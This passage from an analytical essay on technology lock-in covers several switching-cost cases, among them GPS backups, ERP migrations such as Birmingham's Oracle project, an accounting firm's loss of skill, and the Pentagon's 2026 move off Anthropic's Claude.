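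The study gives some hope that lost navigation skills can be recovered, since adults with an average age of 38 learned a very demanding spatial skill from scratch. But the drivers who qualified had trained for about 35 hours a week over 39 months, or roughly 5,800 hours each, and about half of the trainees never qualified. Earlier research on retired drivers hints that the brain changes reverse after they stop working.

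Trainees are not paid for those hours and have to recoup the lost income later through fares. Passengers, meanwhile, have a cheaper substitute in private hire drivers, who don't have to pass the Knowledge and can navigate by phone. According to the London Assembly's *TfL's Taxi and Private Hire Action Plan*, the number of licensed taxis fell by 35 percent in the ten years to 2023–24, from 22,810. The assembly cites the cost of a cab and the Knowledge among the reasons. Across England, the number of taxis fell by 7 percent between 2024 and 2026, while the number of private hire vehicles grew by 13 percent, according to the Department for Transport's *Taxi and private hire vehicle statistics, England* (2026).

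Charles Wright reports in *Building a future for London's black cab trade* that only 104 new drivers joined in 2024, and that the think tank Centre for London expects the trade could disappear by 2045. London had 16,290 licensed drivers in October 2025, according to DM News' *London taxi driver numbers continue to fall* (2025). If a career lasts 30 years, the city would need about 540 new drivers a year to keep that number. Applications have recovered from 440 in 2022 to 742 in the first eleven months of 2025, according to Transport for London, the city's transport authority, which has also made the process quicker for dedicated applicants. If half of the 2025 applicants qualify, as in Woollett and Maguire's sample, they would add about 370 drivers, still fewer than the 540 needed.

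Such a rule can preserve a skill among licence holders, but it can't make customers choose them. Their next competitor may not need a driver. Foot (2026) reports in *'Don't Wayve goodbye to drivers' jobs'* that 15 self-driving cars began taking passengers in Westminster in September 2026, each with a person on board who could take over. Logue (2026) adds in *'It is just wrong'* that the full launch has slipped to 2027.

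### Star sights and radio beacons

Institutions faced a different choice from drivers, because they could decide deliberately whether to keep an old method in reserve.

A navigator at sea can find a ship's position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant, noting the exact time and consulting printed tables. A good navigator gets within a mile or two. The US Naval Academy cut its full course in this method, celestial navigation, in the late 1990s, and the fleet stopped training people in it some years later. In 2015 the academy brought back brief lessons, partly because officers worried that an enemy could disrupt GPS. Bringing them back was easy because the tables still existed, sextants are simple instruments, and the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, since international rules require officers on merchant ships to know it. As with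 the taxi drivers, a licensing rule had preserved a skill that most of its holders rarely needed. A few hours of lessons don't make an expert, though, and a position that is off by a mile is too imprecise for entering a harbor, even if it is useful in mid-ocean.

Loran-C, a network of radio transmitters on land, was harder to bring back. A receiver compared the arrival times of signals from several stations and could place a ship or aircraft within about a quarter of a nautical mile. The signals were far stronger than those from satellites and therefore harder to jam. A panel under Bradford Parkinson, who had led the development of GPS, recommended that the government modernise the network and keep it as a backup for 20 years. The Coast Guard instead switched it off on February 8, 2010. The administration argued that the country no longer needed it and expected to save about $190 million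 over five years. Within months the Coast Guard had demolished a mast in Alaska taller than the Empire State Building's roof.

The estimated cost of an outage is much larger than that saving. A 2019 study by RTI International for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that an outage would cost about $1 billion a day, and as much as $45 billion if it lasted a month during planting season, when farmers steer their tractors by GPS. Much of the loss would come from losing the GPS time signal, which telephone networks use to synchronize their equipment. The consultancy London Economics estimated in 2023 that losing satellite navigation for a week would cost Britain £7.6 billion.

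Loran-C cost about $38 million a year to run. Suppose a GPS outage caused losses of $1 billion a day and a modernized Loran-C prevented only a tenth of them. The network would have paid for itself if GPS failed for about nine hours a year on average, or for one month every 79 years. The actual return would have been lower, because a signal is a backup only for people who own a receiver, and by 2010 few did. The government would have had to persuade or require telephone companies and ship owners to buy equipment that they hoped never to use. But the calculation shows that the case for closing the network relied on a very low estimate of the risk, or on leaving others to bear the losses.

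Aviation kept more of its backups. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had about 900 older radio beacons, which tell a pilot the aircraft's direction from a fixed point. It has been reducing that number and plans to keep about 590 as a backup. Over most of the mainland United States, the remaining beacons are meant to let a pilot who loses GPS reach and land at an airport within 100 nautical miles. Large aircraft also carry inertial systems, which track movement from the last known position without any outside signal but gradually become less accurate. The FAA had a reason to pay for the beacons because it was also responsible for the safety of the flights that would need them. The Coast Guard ran Loran, but most of the losses in a GPS outage would fall on telephone companies, farmers and other businesses.

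### Jamming and spoofing

Jamming and spoofing have tested these decisions since the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East began. Jamming drowns out the satellites' faint signals with noise. Spoofing sends false signals that make a receiver report the wrong position or time without warning. The International Air Transport Association reported that airlines lost satellite signals about 220 percent more often in 2024 than in 2021. OpsGroup, an association of pilots and flight operators, found that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day at the start of 2024 and about 1,500 by that August.

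Users are only slightly locked in to GPS, but they depend substantially on satellite navigation in general. Modern phones and many other receivers also pick up the European, Chinese and Russian satellites, so a user can do without the American system quite easily. But all these systems send weak signals on similar frequencies, and a jammer can block them together.

Airliners mostly kept flying through the interference, using inertial systems, ground beacons and help from air traffic controllers. But at Tartu in Estonia, two Finnair flights from Helsinki turned back in late April 2024 because they could not land, and the airline then suspended the route for a month. Most of the airports Finnair served had another approach method, but Tartu's relied on GPS. The Estonian authorities set up an approach that used ground equipment, and flights resumed in early June. An airport can restore a backup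 in weeks when the beacons, aircraft equipment and trained crews still exist, as they did in this case because airlines had kept them for other airports.

Ships have fewer layers of protection. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts suspected that jamming had given its crew a false position. The crew presumably still had radar and charts. If the analysts were right, the problem was more a failure to check the GPS position against them in time than a lack of skill.

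Governments have been slow to rebuild what they removed. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Transportation to create a land-based backup for the GPS time signal if money became available. The department tested technologies from eleven companies and found that none could replace GPS for every purpose. By the end of 2025 it had not built a national system. Britain went further in November 2025, putting £155 million toward backups and monitoring, including a modern version of Loran. South Korea and China already run such systems.

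### Traffic data and Apple Maps

Phone navigation apps choose routes using data from other drivers as well as from satellites. Hagiu and Wright use Google Maps as their main example of a product that learns across users. Phones with the app report their position and speed, and the service averages these reports for each stretch of road and combines the result with records of how traffic usually develops at that hour. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart with 99 phones along empty Berlin streets, and Google Maps marked the streets as congested.

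A traffic service with more users has the greatest advantage on quiet roads, where there is usually little congestion to report. If the speeds of cars on a road typically differ from the average by 10 kilometers an hour, an estimate from n phones is typically off by 10/√n. The error is 1 kilometer an hour with 100 phones and 2 with 25, a difference no driver would notice. On a country road where the larger service has four phones in an hour and its rival has one, the errors are 5 and 10, and late at night the rival may have no phones there at all. Live traffic data also lose most of their value within the hour, so a rival needs enough phones on the road today but doesn't have to match ten years of past data.

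In September 2012 Apple, a latecomer to digital mapping, replaced Google's maps on the iPhone with its own. The new app put towns in the wrong place, lacked public transport directions and showed some bridges as distorted. Police in the Australian state of Victoria warned drivers not to use it after several became stranded in a remote national park on their way to the city of Mildura. Within ten days of the launch, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, apologised and suggested that customers use competitors' maps in the meantime.

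Google released its own iPhone app that December, so people could easily switch back, and millions did. Yet in 2015 Apple told the Associated Press that iPhone users used its maps more than three times as often as the next most popular map app. In 2018 Apple announced that it was rebuilding the map with data from its own survey vehicles and fragments of trips collected from iPhones. It finished the U.S. version in January 2020.

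This is good evidence that a lead in map data can be overcome, but weak evidence that an ordinary entrant could overcome it. In Hagiu and Wright's model, an entrant with less data can still win by selling below cost at first, but an app that is already free has no price to cut. Apple instead got users by making its app the default for opening addresses. Their phones then supplied the traffic data the app needed to improve, and they took wrong turns in the meantime. A company that did not make the phone would have had to pay people to use its app. The usage figures also reflect the default setting, as they do for search engines, so they don't show that Apple's maps were already as good as Google's in 2015. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, took more than seven years to replace the map itself.

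### Who paid for the way back

| What GPS or its maps displaced | Has anyone gone back? | What it took | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star sights in the US Navy | Partly, from 2015 | Brief lessons | The Navy |
| Drivers' knowledge of London | It never stopped, but the trade is shrinking | About 5,800 hours per driver | Trainees, then passengers |
| Ground-based landing approach at Tartu | Yes, in about a month | Existing beacons and aircraft equipment | Estonian authorities, and passengers without flights |
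| Loran-C in the United States | No | New transmitters and new receivers | Nobody so far |
| Google's maps as the iPhone default | Yes, Apple replaced them | Over seven years and a new survey | Apple, and users who got bad directions |

The cheap returns to older navigation methods all relied on skills or equipment that another group had kept for its own reasons. The Navy could borrow from the merchant marine, and Tartu could use equipment that aircraft carried for other airports. If every school had dropped the sextant and every airport its beacons, going back would have cost far more, although no single school or airport would have seen that cost in its own budget. Loran came close to this, since most of its users had given up their receivers before the Coast Guard shut down the transmitters.

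Satellite navigation also shows a limit of measuring lock-in by whether people want to leave. Hardly any driver, pilot or captain wants to give up GPS, and by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard their dependence is mostly harmless. But they need to be able to navigate without it during an outage, which may last an afternoon or as long as a nearby war. That ability costs little to maintain while people still use the old method every day, but those who benefit most from it don't pay to maintain it.

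## Enterprise resource planning software and the cost of replacing it

Many large companies and public bodies run on enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which keeps accounts, stock, orders and payroll in one shared database. Two of the biggest suppliers are the German company SAP and the American company Oracle. An organisation that replaces this software pays most of the bill itself, whereas much of the loss from a GPS failure falls on organisations that had no say in whether to keep the old beacons. The cost of replacing ERP software therefore appears in the organisation's own budgets and audits.

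### What the software decides

A warehouse clerk who ships 30 boxes of screws records the shipment once. The software lowers the stock figure, adds the sale to the accounts and issues an invoice, and the buying department sees the new figure immediately. If each department kept its own records, people would have to copy the shipment details between departments and find any differences.

The software also makes many small decisions by fixed rules. Suppose a shop sells 40 boxes a day, its supplier delivers in five days, and it wants 60 spare boxes in case of delays. The software orders more when stock falls to 260 boxes (40 × 5 + 60). If a customer with a £20,000 credit limit already owes £17,000 and places a £4,000 order, the software holds the order. It calculates depreciation by spreading the cost of equipment over its useful life, so it charges £6,000 a year for a £30,000 van that should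 last five years.

An experienced buyer or credit manager could probably make any one of these decisions at least as well. The software's advantage is that it applies the rules consistently to every item, every day, and gives all departments the same figures. ERP is therefore limited evidence about moderate accuracy advantages. A depreciation charge is correct if it follows the rule, so there is no three-point accuracy lead that could later shrink, and fixed rules do not improve as records accumulate. ERP projects are better evidence of the cost of replacing a system once other work depends on it.

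### Five parts of the bill

The switching costs of ERP software fall into five parts: data conversion, custom code, retraining, parallel running and lost output.

Data conversion means correcting old records and moving them into the new system's format. If a company has 200,000 customer and supplier records, 2 percent contain a mistake, and a clerk needs 15 minutes to fix each one, the corrections take 1,000 hours, assuming someone finds the mistakes before the new system starts sending invoices.

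Custom code is code a company has added to the standard product. Huxiu's Chinese business article *SAP 跪求客户搬家* ("SAP begs its customers to move", 2026) describes SAP systems that have run for 15 to 20 years, with thousands of lines of custom code and links between programs that nobody has fully documented. For *ERP Migration and Transformation 2026*, Holland (2026) surveyed 296 members of SAPinsider, a community of SAP users, and found that adapting custom code was still the biggest challenge in moving to SAP's newest product.

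The discount grocer Lidl spent seven years trying to replace its in-house stock system with SAP's retail software before giving up in 2018. The German press put the cost at about €500 million. According to press accounts, Lidl valued its stock at purchase prices, whereas the standard SAP product used selling prices, and Lidl had the software altered instead of changing its own practice. Lidl could abandon the project because it still had its old system.

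The cost of retraining includes the time staff spend learning new screens and procedures, and the weeks when they work slowly. During parallel running, the company pays for both the old and new systems until their results agree. Staff may also keep using the old method unofficially. *Trust Before Technology* (Singh, 2026), a consultant's opinion piece on council projects, describes a payroll officer who still calculates overtime by hand before entering it and a team that keeps its own register of property taxes to check the new one.

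Lost output is the hardest cost to budget for because it depends on how badly the change goes. Huxiu estimates that the total cost ranges from a few million dollars for a mid-sized company to a billion for a large multinational, with projects lasting 18 to 36 months.

### Birmingham's move from SAP to Oracle

Birmingham City Council, one of the largest local authorities in Europe, had used SAP since the late 1990s and decided in 2018 to move to Oracle. According to The Stack's *Cost of Birmingham's botched SAP to Oracle migration continues to balloon*, the council planned to have new finance, payroll and purchasing systems by February 2021 for £19 million, including only £1 million for unexpected costs. The system went live in April 2022 and could not produce reliable accounts.

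The council then paid people to do work that the software should have done. Computer Weekly's *Birmingham City Council needs a further £45m to fix ‘disastrous’ Oracle system* reports that finance staff spent months entering data by hand. The Audit Reform Lab, a research group at the University of Sheffield, estimates that manual workarounds cost £500,000 a month, which would add up to the original budget in 38 months. In September 2023 the system still contained just over 9,000 transaction errors, with a net value of more than £73 million.

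Head teachers also waited months to learn their budgets and faced threats of bailiffs over unpaid bills, according to Schools Week's *Birmingham withdraws schools from £100m IT system*. The Conversation reports that the council had to write off £69 million of savings planned for 2023–24.

Published totals for the project differ widely, partly because they cover different things.

| Estimate | When | What it covers |
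|---|---|---|
| £19 million | Original plan | New systems by February 2021 |
| £131 million | February 2024 | The finance and personnel system |
| £216.5 million | August 2024 | Costs to April 2026, apparently including cancelled savings |
| £144 million | March 2026 | Original project, support and relaunch, from 2018–19 to 2027–28 |
| £128.1 million | November 2026 | The Oracle rollout |

The £216.5 million figure comes from *City council faces £216.5M loss over Oracle system debacle* (Clark, 2024), and the £144 million figure comes from *Councillor slams ‘lack of respect’ over delay* (Brock, 2026). The latest and lowest figure, £128 million, comes from *Birmingham's £128m Oracle Failure Lands on Residents, Not Suppliers* (Novaknown, 2026) and is still more than six times the original budget.

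A better-run project would have cost much less, so only part of this is a switching cost that any customer would have to pay. The council blamed flawed configuration, poor data, too little testing and a failure to redesign its procedures. Its auditor, Grant Thornton, found that the council had relied on its suppliers' tools and methods without staff who could judge whether these were good enough. One of the auditors told councillors that there had been "an optimism bias", according to Computer Weekly.

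But the shortage of people who could judge the work may be a result of long dependence. The council had taken its computing back from the outsourcing company Capita only in 2019, a year after deciding to leave SAP. Staff who had spent two decades closing the books in one system probably knew which figures needed checking, and much of that knowledge may not have carried over to the new one.

The council declared itself effectively bankrupt in 2023, when it also faced large equal pay claims, and people still dispute how much Oracle contributed. The Conversation attributes the deficit to the Oracle launch. The Audit Reform Lab, in a report that three trade unions helped commission, called for the government's financial support to be tied to Oracle instead of equal pay. Grant Thornton (2024), the council's auditor, called the report's account of the auditor's role significantly inaccurate and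 misleading.

Despite all this, the council stayed with Oracle. It decided to replace its adapted version with a standard one and paid Oracle nearly £10 million for consulting to help fix the system, according to Novaknown. It later postponed the relaunch from April to July 2026. After spending so much to leave one supplier, the council soon depended on another whose product did not yet work properly.

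Famous failures exaggerate the usual cost of replacing this software, because projects that go well attract less attention. Wyndham City Council in Australia, which serves more than 325,000 people, replaced Oracle and several other systems with TechnologyOne software in three years (Tarre, 2026, *Atturra completes Wyndham council's three-year overhaul*). A TechnologyOne project at Gisborne District Council in New Zealand was meant to take 18 months, but after 57 months it had cost $8.1 million and was still unfinished (Brophy, 2026, *Gisborne District Council TechnologyOne upgrade years behind schedule*). The supplier alone can't explain the difference between the two councils. The evidence for Wyndham's success is weaker than an audit, because it is an announcement about the contractor's completed work and gives no cost.

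### Waiting out SAP's deadline

SAP is ending support for its older product, ECC, which gives customers a reason to switch to its successor, S/4HANA, released in 2015. About 35,000 companies run ECC. Standard support ends on December 31, 2027, according to Ovations' *SAP S/4HANA migration* (2026), and customers can buy extended support until the end of 2030. SAP moved the deadline back from 2025. Companies that move to S/4HANA keep the same supplier but still have to convert data, adapt custom code and retrain staff.

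SAP stopped publishing adoption figures several years ago, so the share of customers who have moved has to come from analysts and surveys.

| Source | Group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | ECC customers, end of 2024 | 39% had bought a licence for S/4HANA |
| Holland | 296 SAPinsider members, early 2026 | 55% had installed it somewhere, 34% had finished moving |
| ITdaily | German-speaking customers | 27% planned to move by the end of 2027, half by the end of 2030 |

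Gartner's *SAP S/4HANA adoption reaches 39% of ECC customers by Q4 2024* (2025) counts licences, which a company can own for years before it switches. Holland's survey probably over-represents companies that have switched, since Holland also estimates that 20,000 to 25,000 of the 35,000 existing customers had not bought a licence by March 2026. That would leave only 29 to 43 percent with a licence, and fewer that had finished switching, so most customers were probably still running ECC less than two years before the deadline. ITdaily's *Half of SAP customers will miss the 2027 migration deadline* suggests that many expect to stay on it well beyond that.

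A simpler explanation for this apparent lock-in is that the old software still does the job. Huxiu argues that a system a company has adjusted for 15 years runs its finances and purchasing well enough, and that spending millions to replace it would be hard to justify. Gartner's *Competitive Landscape* (2024) reports that more than 22,000 customers had not bought S/4HANA because they struggled to make a business case. In Holland's survey, half of the companies with no plans to move could not show that moving was worth it, but that group included only about 15 companies, so the result is weak evidence.

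A rough calculation shows why waiting can make sense. If moving to S/4HANA would cost a company $5 million, and it could earn 8 percent a year on that money elsewhere, each year of delay is worth $400,000. ITdaily gives the premium for extended support as 2 percent. Even if that applies to the original price of the licences, which is much larger than the yearly support fee, a company with $10 million of licences would pay $200,000 a year. Waiting would then leave it $200,000 a year better off, so it should wait unless the new system would be worth more than that to it each year.

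This calculation is sensitive to consultants' fees, and Holland expects a shortage of consultants as the deadline approaches. If the shortage raised the cost of the project by more than about 13 percent over three years, the company would lose money by waiting even if the new system brought no benefit.

Some companies also have good reasons to move. Companies in Holland's survey that had already moved reported better performance and easier connections to other SAP products, and Huxiu reports that IBM cut its infrastructure costs by 30 percent after completing its move in 2024. But these companies expected to gain, so their results don't show what reluctant companies would get. If the new product would bring a company little benefit, its past choice of ECC constrains it but does it no harm, which Liebowitz and Margolis would call first-degree path dependence. If the new product would be worth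 $150,000 a year once installed and only the $5 million cost prevents the move, the company is locked in but still right to stay for now.

### Evidence from federal computer purchases

*Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement?* (1993), by the economist Shane Greenstein, takes a statistical approach to how often an incumbent keeps a customer that would have chosen another supplier if it were starting afresh. Case studies and deadlines don't show how often this happens. Greenstein studied US federal agencies' purchases of mainframes, the large central computers of the time. Federal rules encouraged agencies to seek competing bids, so habit should have mattered less than in a private company.

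Greenstein found that agencies tended to buy from a supplier whose machines they already owned, even after allowing for other characteristics that made an agency and a supplier a good match. Compatibility with an agency's existing machines also affected its choice. Both findings are consistent with switching costs, because an agency that buys an incompatible machine has to rewrite its programs.

As with Fourie's journal articles, merit that the data do not record may explain part of the pattern. An agency that first chose a supplier because its machines suited the work would choose it again for the same reason. The study is therefore better evidence that incumbents have an advantage than of how large that advantage is. It also covers mainframe purchases from decades ago, which are an imperfect guide to software.

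The result on compatibility helps in judging SAP's position. S/4HANA requires customers to adapt their old code, so those that stay with SAP have to pay some of the costs that would normally deter them from leaving. The forced upgrade is therefore a good moment for rivals to win customers.

### The European case on support terms

A supplier can also raise the cost of leaving through its contracts. In September 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into the terms on which SAP supported ERP software that customers run on their own servers. Independent firms also support this software, often on better terms. Its four objections appear in the European Commission's *Commission accepts binding commitments by SAP to address competition concerns*:

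- SAP kept customers from ending support for licences they no longer used.
- It charged customers who left its support and later came back. In some cases they paid as much as if they had never left.
- It repeatedly extended the initial period in which customers could not end support.
- It required customers to buy the same type of support from SAP for all their SAP software of this kind, so they couldn't use a cheaper firm for part of it.

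The Commission accepted legally binding commitments from SAP that apply worldwide for ten years from July 10, 2026, without finding that SAP had broken the law. SAP (2026) maintains that its practices match industry standards.

The new charge for returning customers is much lower. Suppose a company that pays €1 million a year for support leaves for three years and then comes back. Under the old terms, it could have owed about €3 million. Under SAP's published terms, it would now owe half of the fees it missed or six months' fees, whichever is less, which comes to €500,000. This makes it much less risky to try an independent support firm, because a company that regrets the move can afford to return.

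The commitments do little to help a company stop using SAP's software. They may even keep ECC in use longer, because cheaper support makes it easier to stay. Rimini Street, one of the independent firms, offers to support ECC until 2040 for less than half of SAP's yearly fee, according to Huxiu. Companies that do this avoid SAP's deadline but don't get the new features.

Forrester's *SAP's EU Settlement Shifts ERP Customer Leverage* notes that the commitments exclude SAP's cloud products. Holland's survey suggests that companies moving to S/4HANA now are more likely than before to choose the cloud version. The commitments will therefore cover fewer customers each year, unless the Commission opens a similar case about the cloud.

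### An accounting firm that lost a skill

None of these cost estimates includes skill loss, because a company may not know about it until after it switches. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a northern European accounting firm where this happened. The firm, called AccComp in the paper, has nearly 1,000 employees. The researchers went there in 2016 to ask how automation affected accountants' work, and three experienced accountants told them that they were struggling with a task that software used to do. The researchers followed this up, and by 2020 they had carried out 25 interviews with 16 people, 13 from the firm, two from the software's supplier and one from a national association of accounting firms.

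The task was keeping track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machines. This is difficult because a company's accounts and its tax return can use different depreciation rules. In an invented example, a €100,000 machine loses €10,000 a year in the accounts, while the tax rules allow 25 percent of the remaining value, which is €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years, the two records differ by €23,750. From the fifth year, the tax depreciation is less than the €10,000 in the accounts, so the difference shrinks. An accountant has to follow this for every asset, and a mistake that goes unnoticed for several years is hard to trace.

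The firm's accountants did much of this by hand until 2008, when the firm bought a specialised program. The accountants entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and the program calculated everything else and produced reports that looked just like the tax office's forms. Its supplier updated it whenever the law changed. The tax office had often sent questions about errors, but the program worked so well that these almost stopped.

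In 2015 senior managers decided to reduce the number of systems by moving everything to one accounting platform. They did not realise how much the old program had been doing. The new platform had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. Some months later, the tax office and clients began asking why balance sheets did not match, and one client asked how it could trust the firm's figures. Nobody had recorded the differences between accounting and tax depreciation, because the old program had always done it automatically and the accountants had not known that it needed doing. The firm had to hire consultants from the old program's supplier to find and correct the errors.

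### How the loss stayed hidden

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with feedback loops, using a pattern that the management writer Peter Senge calls "shifting the burden". The burden here was a slow and difficult task, which the firm could reduce in two ways:

- By working attentively, accountants gain skill, and the task becomes easier. This takes time, and the benefit comes later.
- By relying on the program, they get relief at once.

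Because the program was never wrong, the accountants stopped paying attention to what it did, keeping up with tax law, and checking its reports. Their skill declined, which would have made the work harder to do themselves, so they needed the program more. The program also made the unit more productive, so managers saw no reason to insist on training, and the accountants had even less reason to pay attention. These feedback loops resemble the one in Huang and Vishnoi's model of delegation, except that complacency drives them as well as the machine's better results.

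As a precaution, the firm had made one accountant responsible for understanding the program, attending outside courses and teaching the others. The program could also explain its calculations, but the accountants rarely used the explanations. One recalled losing interest during the training because the software had already worked everything out. Nobody tested the accountants' skills. The explanations may even have reassured them that they could look up the answer if they needed it.

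The program's accuracy also removed the usual signs that accountants had misunderstood something. Before 2008, questions from the tax office would have shown them their mistakes. Afterwards, they could submit reports unread and copy the program's suggested answers to any questions that did arrive, without problems. The accountant responsible for the program left soon after the firm dropped it, taking much of the remaining knowledge with them.

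Relearning was slow and unpleasant. The accountants studied old client files and took apart spreadsheets exported from the program to work out how it had reached its figures. They read its manual and the tax regulations and asked colleagues in other departments for help. The firm ran workshops on example cases, made outside courses compulsory and had the accountants write their own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the change, their skills were clearly improving. The firm then automated some of the repetitive parts, but it now expected its teams to understand the work themselves.

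The firm was able to recover because others had kept the knowledge, much as the US Navy could bring back navigation by the stars. The supplier's consultants could trace the errors, and the regulations and courses still existed. If the program had used unwritten rules learned from data, there might have been no manual explaining them.

The firm's managers dropped the program because they underestimated how hard it would be to replace, not knowing that their accountants could no longer do the task. Had they known, they might have kept it, and the firm would have looked locked in. Leaving led to errors, consultants' fees and time spent relearning the skill. So a firm's decision to leave a system does not prove that leaving was easy.

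The study has clear limits. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills themselves, most accounts of the years before 2015 are from memory, and nobody ever measured the accountants' skill. Two of the accountants had joined the unit around the time the program arrived, so they may never have fully learned what they later lacked. Practising accountants found the researchers' model plausible, but that doesn't show how common such losses are. The evidence is unusual because the firm removed the program. In most firms that still have one, the same loss could exist without anyone having a reason to look for it.

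Singh correctly treats unofficial spreadsheets as a sign that staff don't trust a new system. But an accountant who had kept calculating a few clients' depreciation by hand as a check would have noticed in 2015 that the new platform left something out.

### Whether AI has made switching cheaper

AI can now do much of the programming in a migration, such as translating custom code and writing tests for it. Sobrado (2026), in *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in*, argues that AI does the tedious work that once made migrations painful, so customers can bargain harder. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't compare the costs of projects with and without AI. In Holland's survey, only 20 percent of companies listed automated tools for repairing code among the technologies for their projects, even though custom code was their biggest difficulty. Precisely (2026), a data software company, reported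 in November that its survey found both AI use and migration challenges growing.

The amount AI saves depends on how much of the replacement cost is programming. In this hypothetical example, AI cuts the cost of custom code by 70 percent and of data conversion by 40 percent, and leaves other costs unchanged.

| Part of a $5 million project | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Custom code | $1.5 million | $0.45 million |
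| Data conversion | $1.0 million | $0.6 million |
| Retraining | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| Parallel running | $0.75 million | $0.75 million |
| Lost output | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Total | $5.0 million | $3.55 million |

The total falls by 29 percent, and even if the code cost nothing, the company would still have to pay for everything else. Many of Birmingham's problems were in testing, training and redesigning procedures, where AI may help but people have to decide how the organisation should work. However, AI that can read old code might recover rules that nobody wrote down, which the accounting firm's staff did by taking spreadsheets apart.

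Rapid improvement in AI makes migration cheaper, but it also gives a company a reason to wait. In the earlier calculation, the company should move now if the new system is worth more than $200,000 a year. If migration costs $3.55 million, that threshold drops to $84,000. But if the company expects AI to cut the cost by a further 10 percent next year, waiting a year saves another $355,000, and the threshold rises to about $440,000.

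New suppliers have also begun to reduce the cost of leaving. Huxiu describes start-ups selling AI-based accounting software that they claim meets 80 percent of customers' needs for a tenth of SAP's price. Some also pay customers' penalties for ending their old contracts. Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a better product to offer this kind of early discount. So far, these start-ups serve only the finance departments of mid-sized companies, which have less custom code and fewer connected systems than a multinational.

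SAP is also using AI to attract customers to its new product, S/4HANA. It offers more than 200 AI agents that can carry out tasks in the software, but customers who stay on ECC with independent support don't get them. According to Huxiu, SAP charges for the agents by use, and the typical customer has paid 22 percent more than it expected. A company that hands work to these agents would also have to replace them if it left SAP, and by then its staff might be out of practice at the tasks.

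## Replacing one AI model with another in 2026

Replacing accounting software can take years, partly because companies have spent decades building on it. Organisations have used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for only a few years, so replacing one should be easier. In 2026 the US Department of Defense told its staff to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model, within six months, although many of them preferred it to the alternatives. This is a useful test because organisations rarely have to give up a system their users like, and press reports give enough dates to follow the case from start to finish.

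### A model that was slightly ahead

Anthropic was the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's checks for classified work, in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. In the summer of 2025 it signed a contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon was also using OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, but only for unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). An official told Axios that Claude would be hard to replace quickly because its rivals were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Claude therefore had a moderate lead and was also the incumbent.

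Claude mostly searched and summarised large amounts of information. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that it worked more like a chatbot on top of existing software than an independent agent, and that it could not set off a weapon. It was a borderline automated decision system, since it often prepared material for a decision without recommending one. But it was also part of Palantir's Maven Smart System, which militaries use for intelligence analysis and targeting, where a summary can come close to a recommendation.

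In the contract dispute, Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the software for all lawful purposes. At the end of February 2026, President Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude. In early March, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). A federal judge in California struck down the blacklisting in August but left the Pentagon free to drop Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI 2026). An appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Federal Times 2026).

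### Seven months from order to exit

Few people who worked with the system expected the deadline to hold. In a Reuters story that Air Force Times carried on March 19, Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor spoke only of "months". On Saunders's estimate, the change would have ended between March and September 2027.

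Some staff also delayed on purpose. One technologist said colleagues were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle.

Waiting can be sensible when an order may be withdrawn. Suppose an office needs 100 working days to rebuild its workflows if it starts at once, and 130 if it rushes at the end. If there is a 40 percent chance that the order will be cancelled, waiting takes 78 working days on average (130 × 0.6), so it is the better choice. Starting at once is better if the chance is below about 23 percent. Offices would have delayed much less if the deadline had been firm and everyone had believed it.

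In June, the Defense Department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026). On September 10, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, told reporters that the move of classified AI workloads off Anthropic was about 90 percent complete and would be finished that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On October 5, the BBC reported that the department had stopped using Claude completely, according to *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (Ferreira, 2026).

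*美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reports that the department had planned to finish by the end of August but overran because Claude was part of several systems. It puts the delay at about two months, but the BBC's story appeared only five weeks after the end of August. Either way, the exit took a little over seven months, longer than the order allowed but much less than Saunders's estimate.

Several things may explain why it went faster than he expected. His figure was for certifying a new system, but much of the work may have involved putting a new model into an already approved platform. Before the order, the department had also begun negotiating with the other three companies about classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the first announcement against Anthropic. Staff also had a personal reason to comply. One official told Reuters that "no one wants to end their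 career over this".

The end date shows when people stopped using Claude, but not when they had returned to their earlier level of performance. Michael did not say whether his 90 percent referred to systems, users or tasks, and he had an interest in presenting the change as a success. Nobody has published a comparison of how much work the same units got done before and after the change.

### Two accounts of Maven

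Reports conflict on whether Palantir's Maven, the best-known system that used Claude, had stopped using it by September. Michael said that month that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". Sources reportedly told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven shortly before October.

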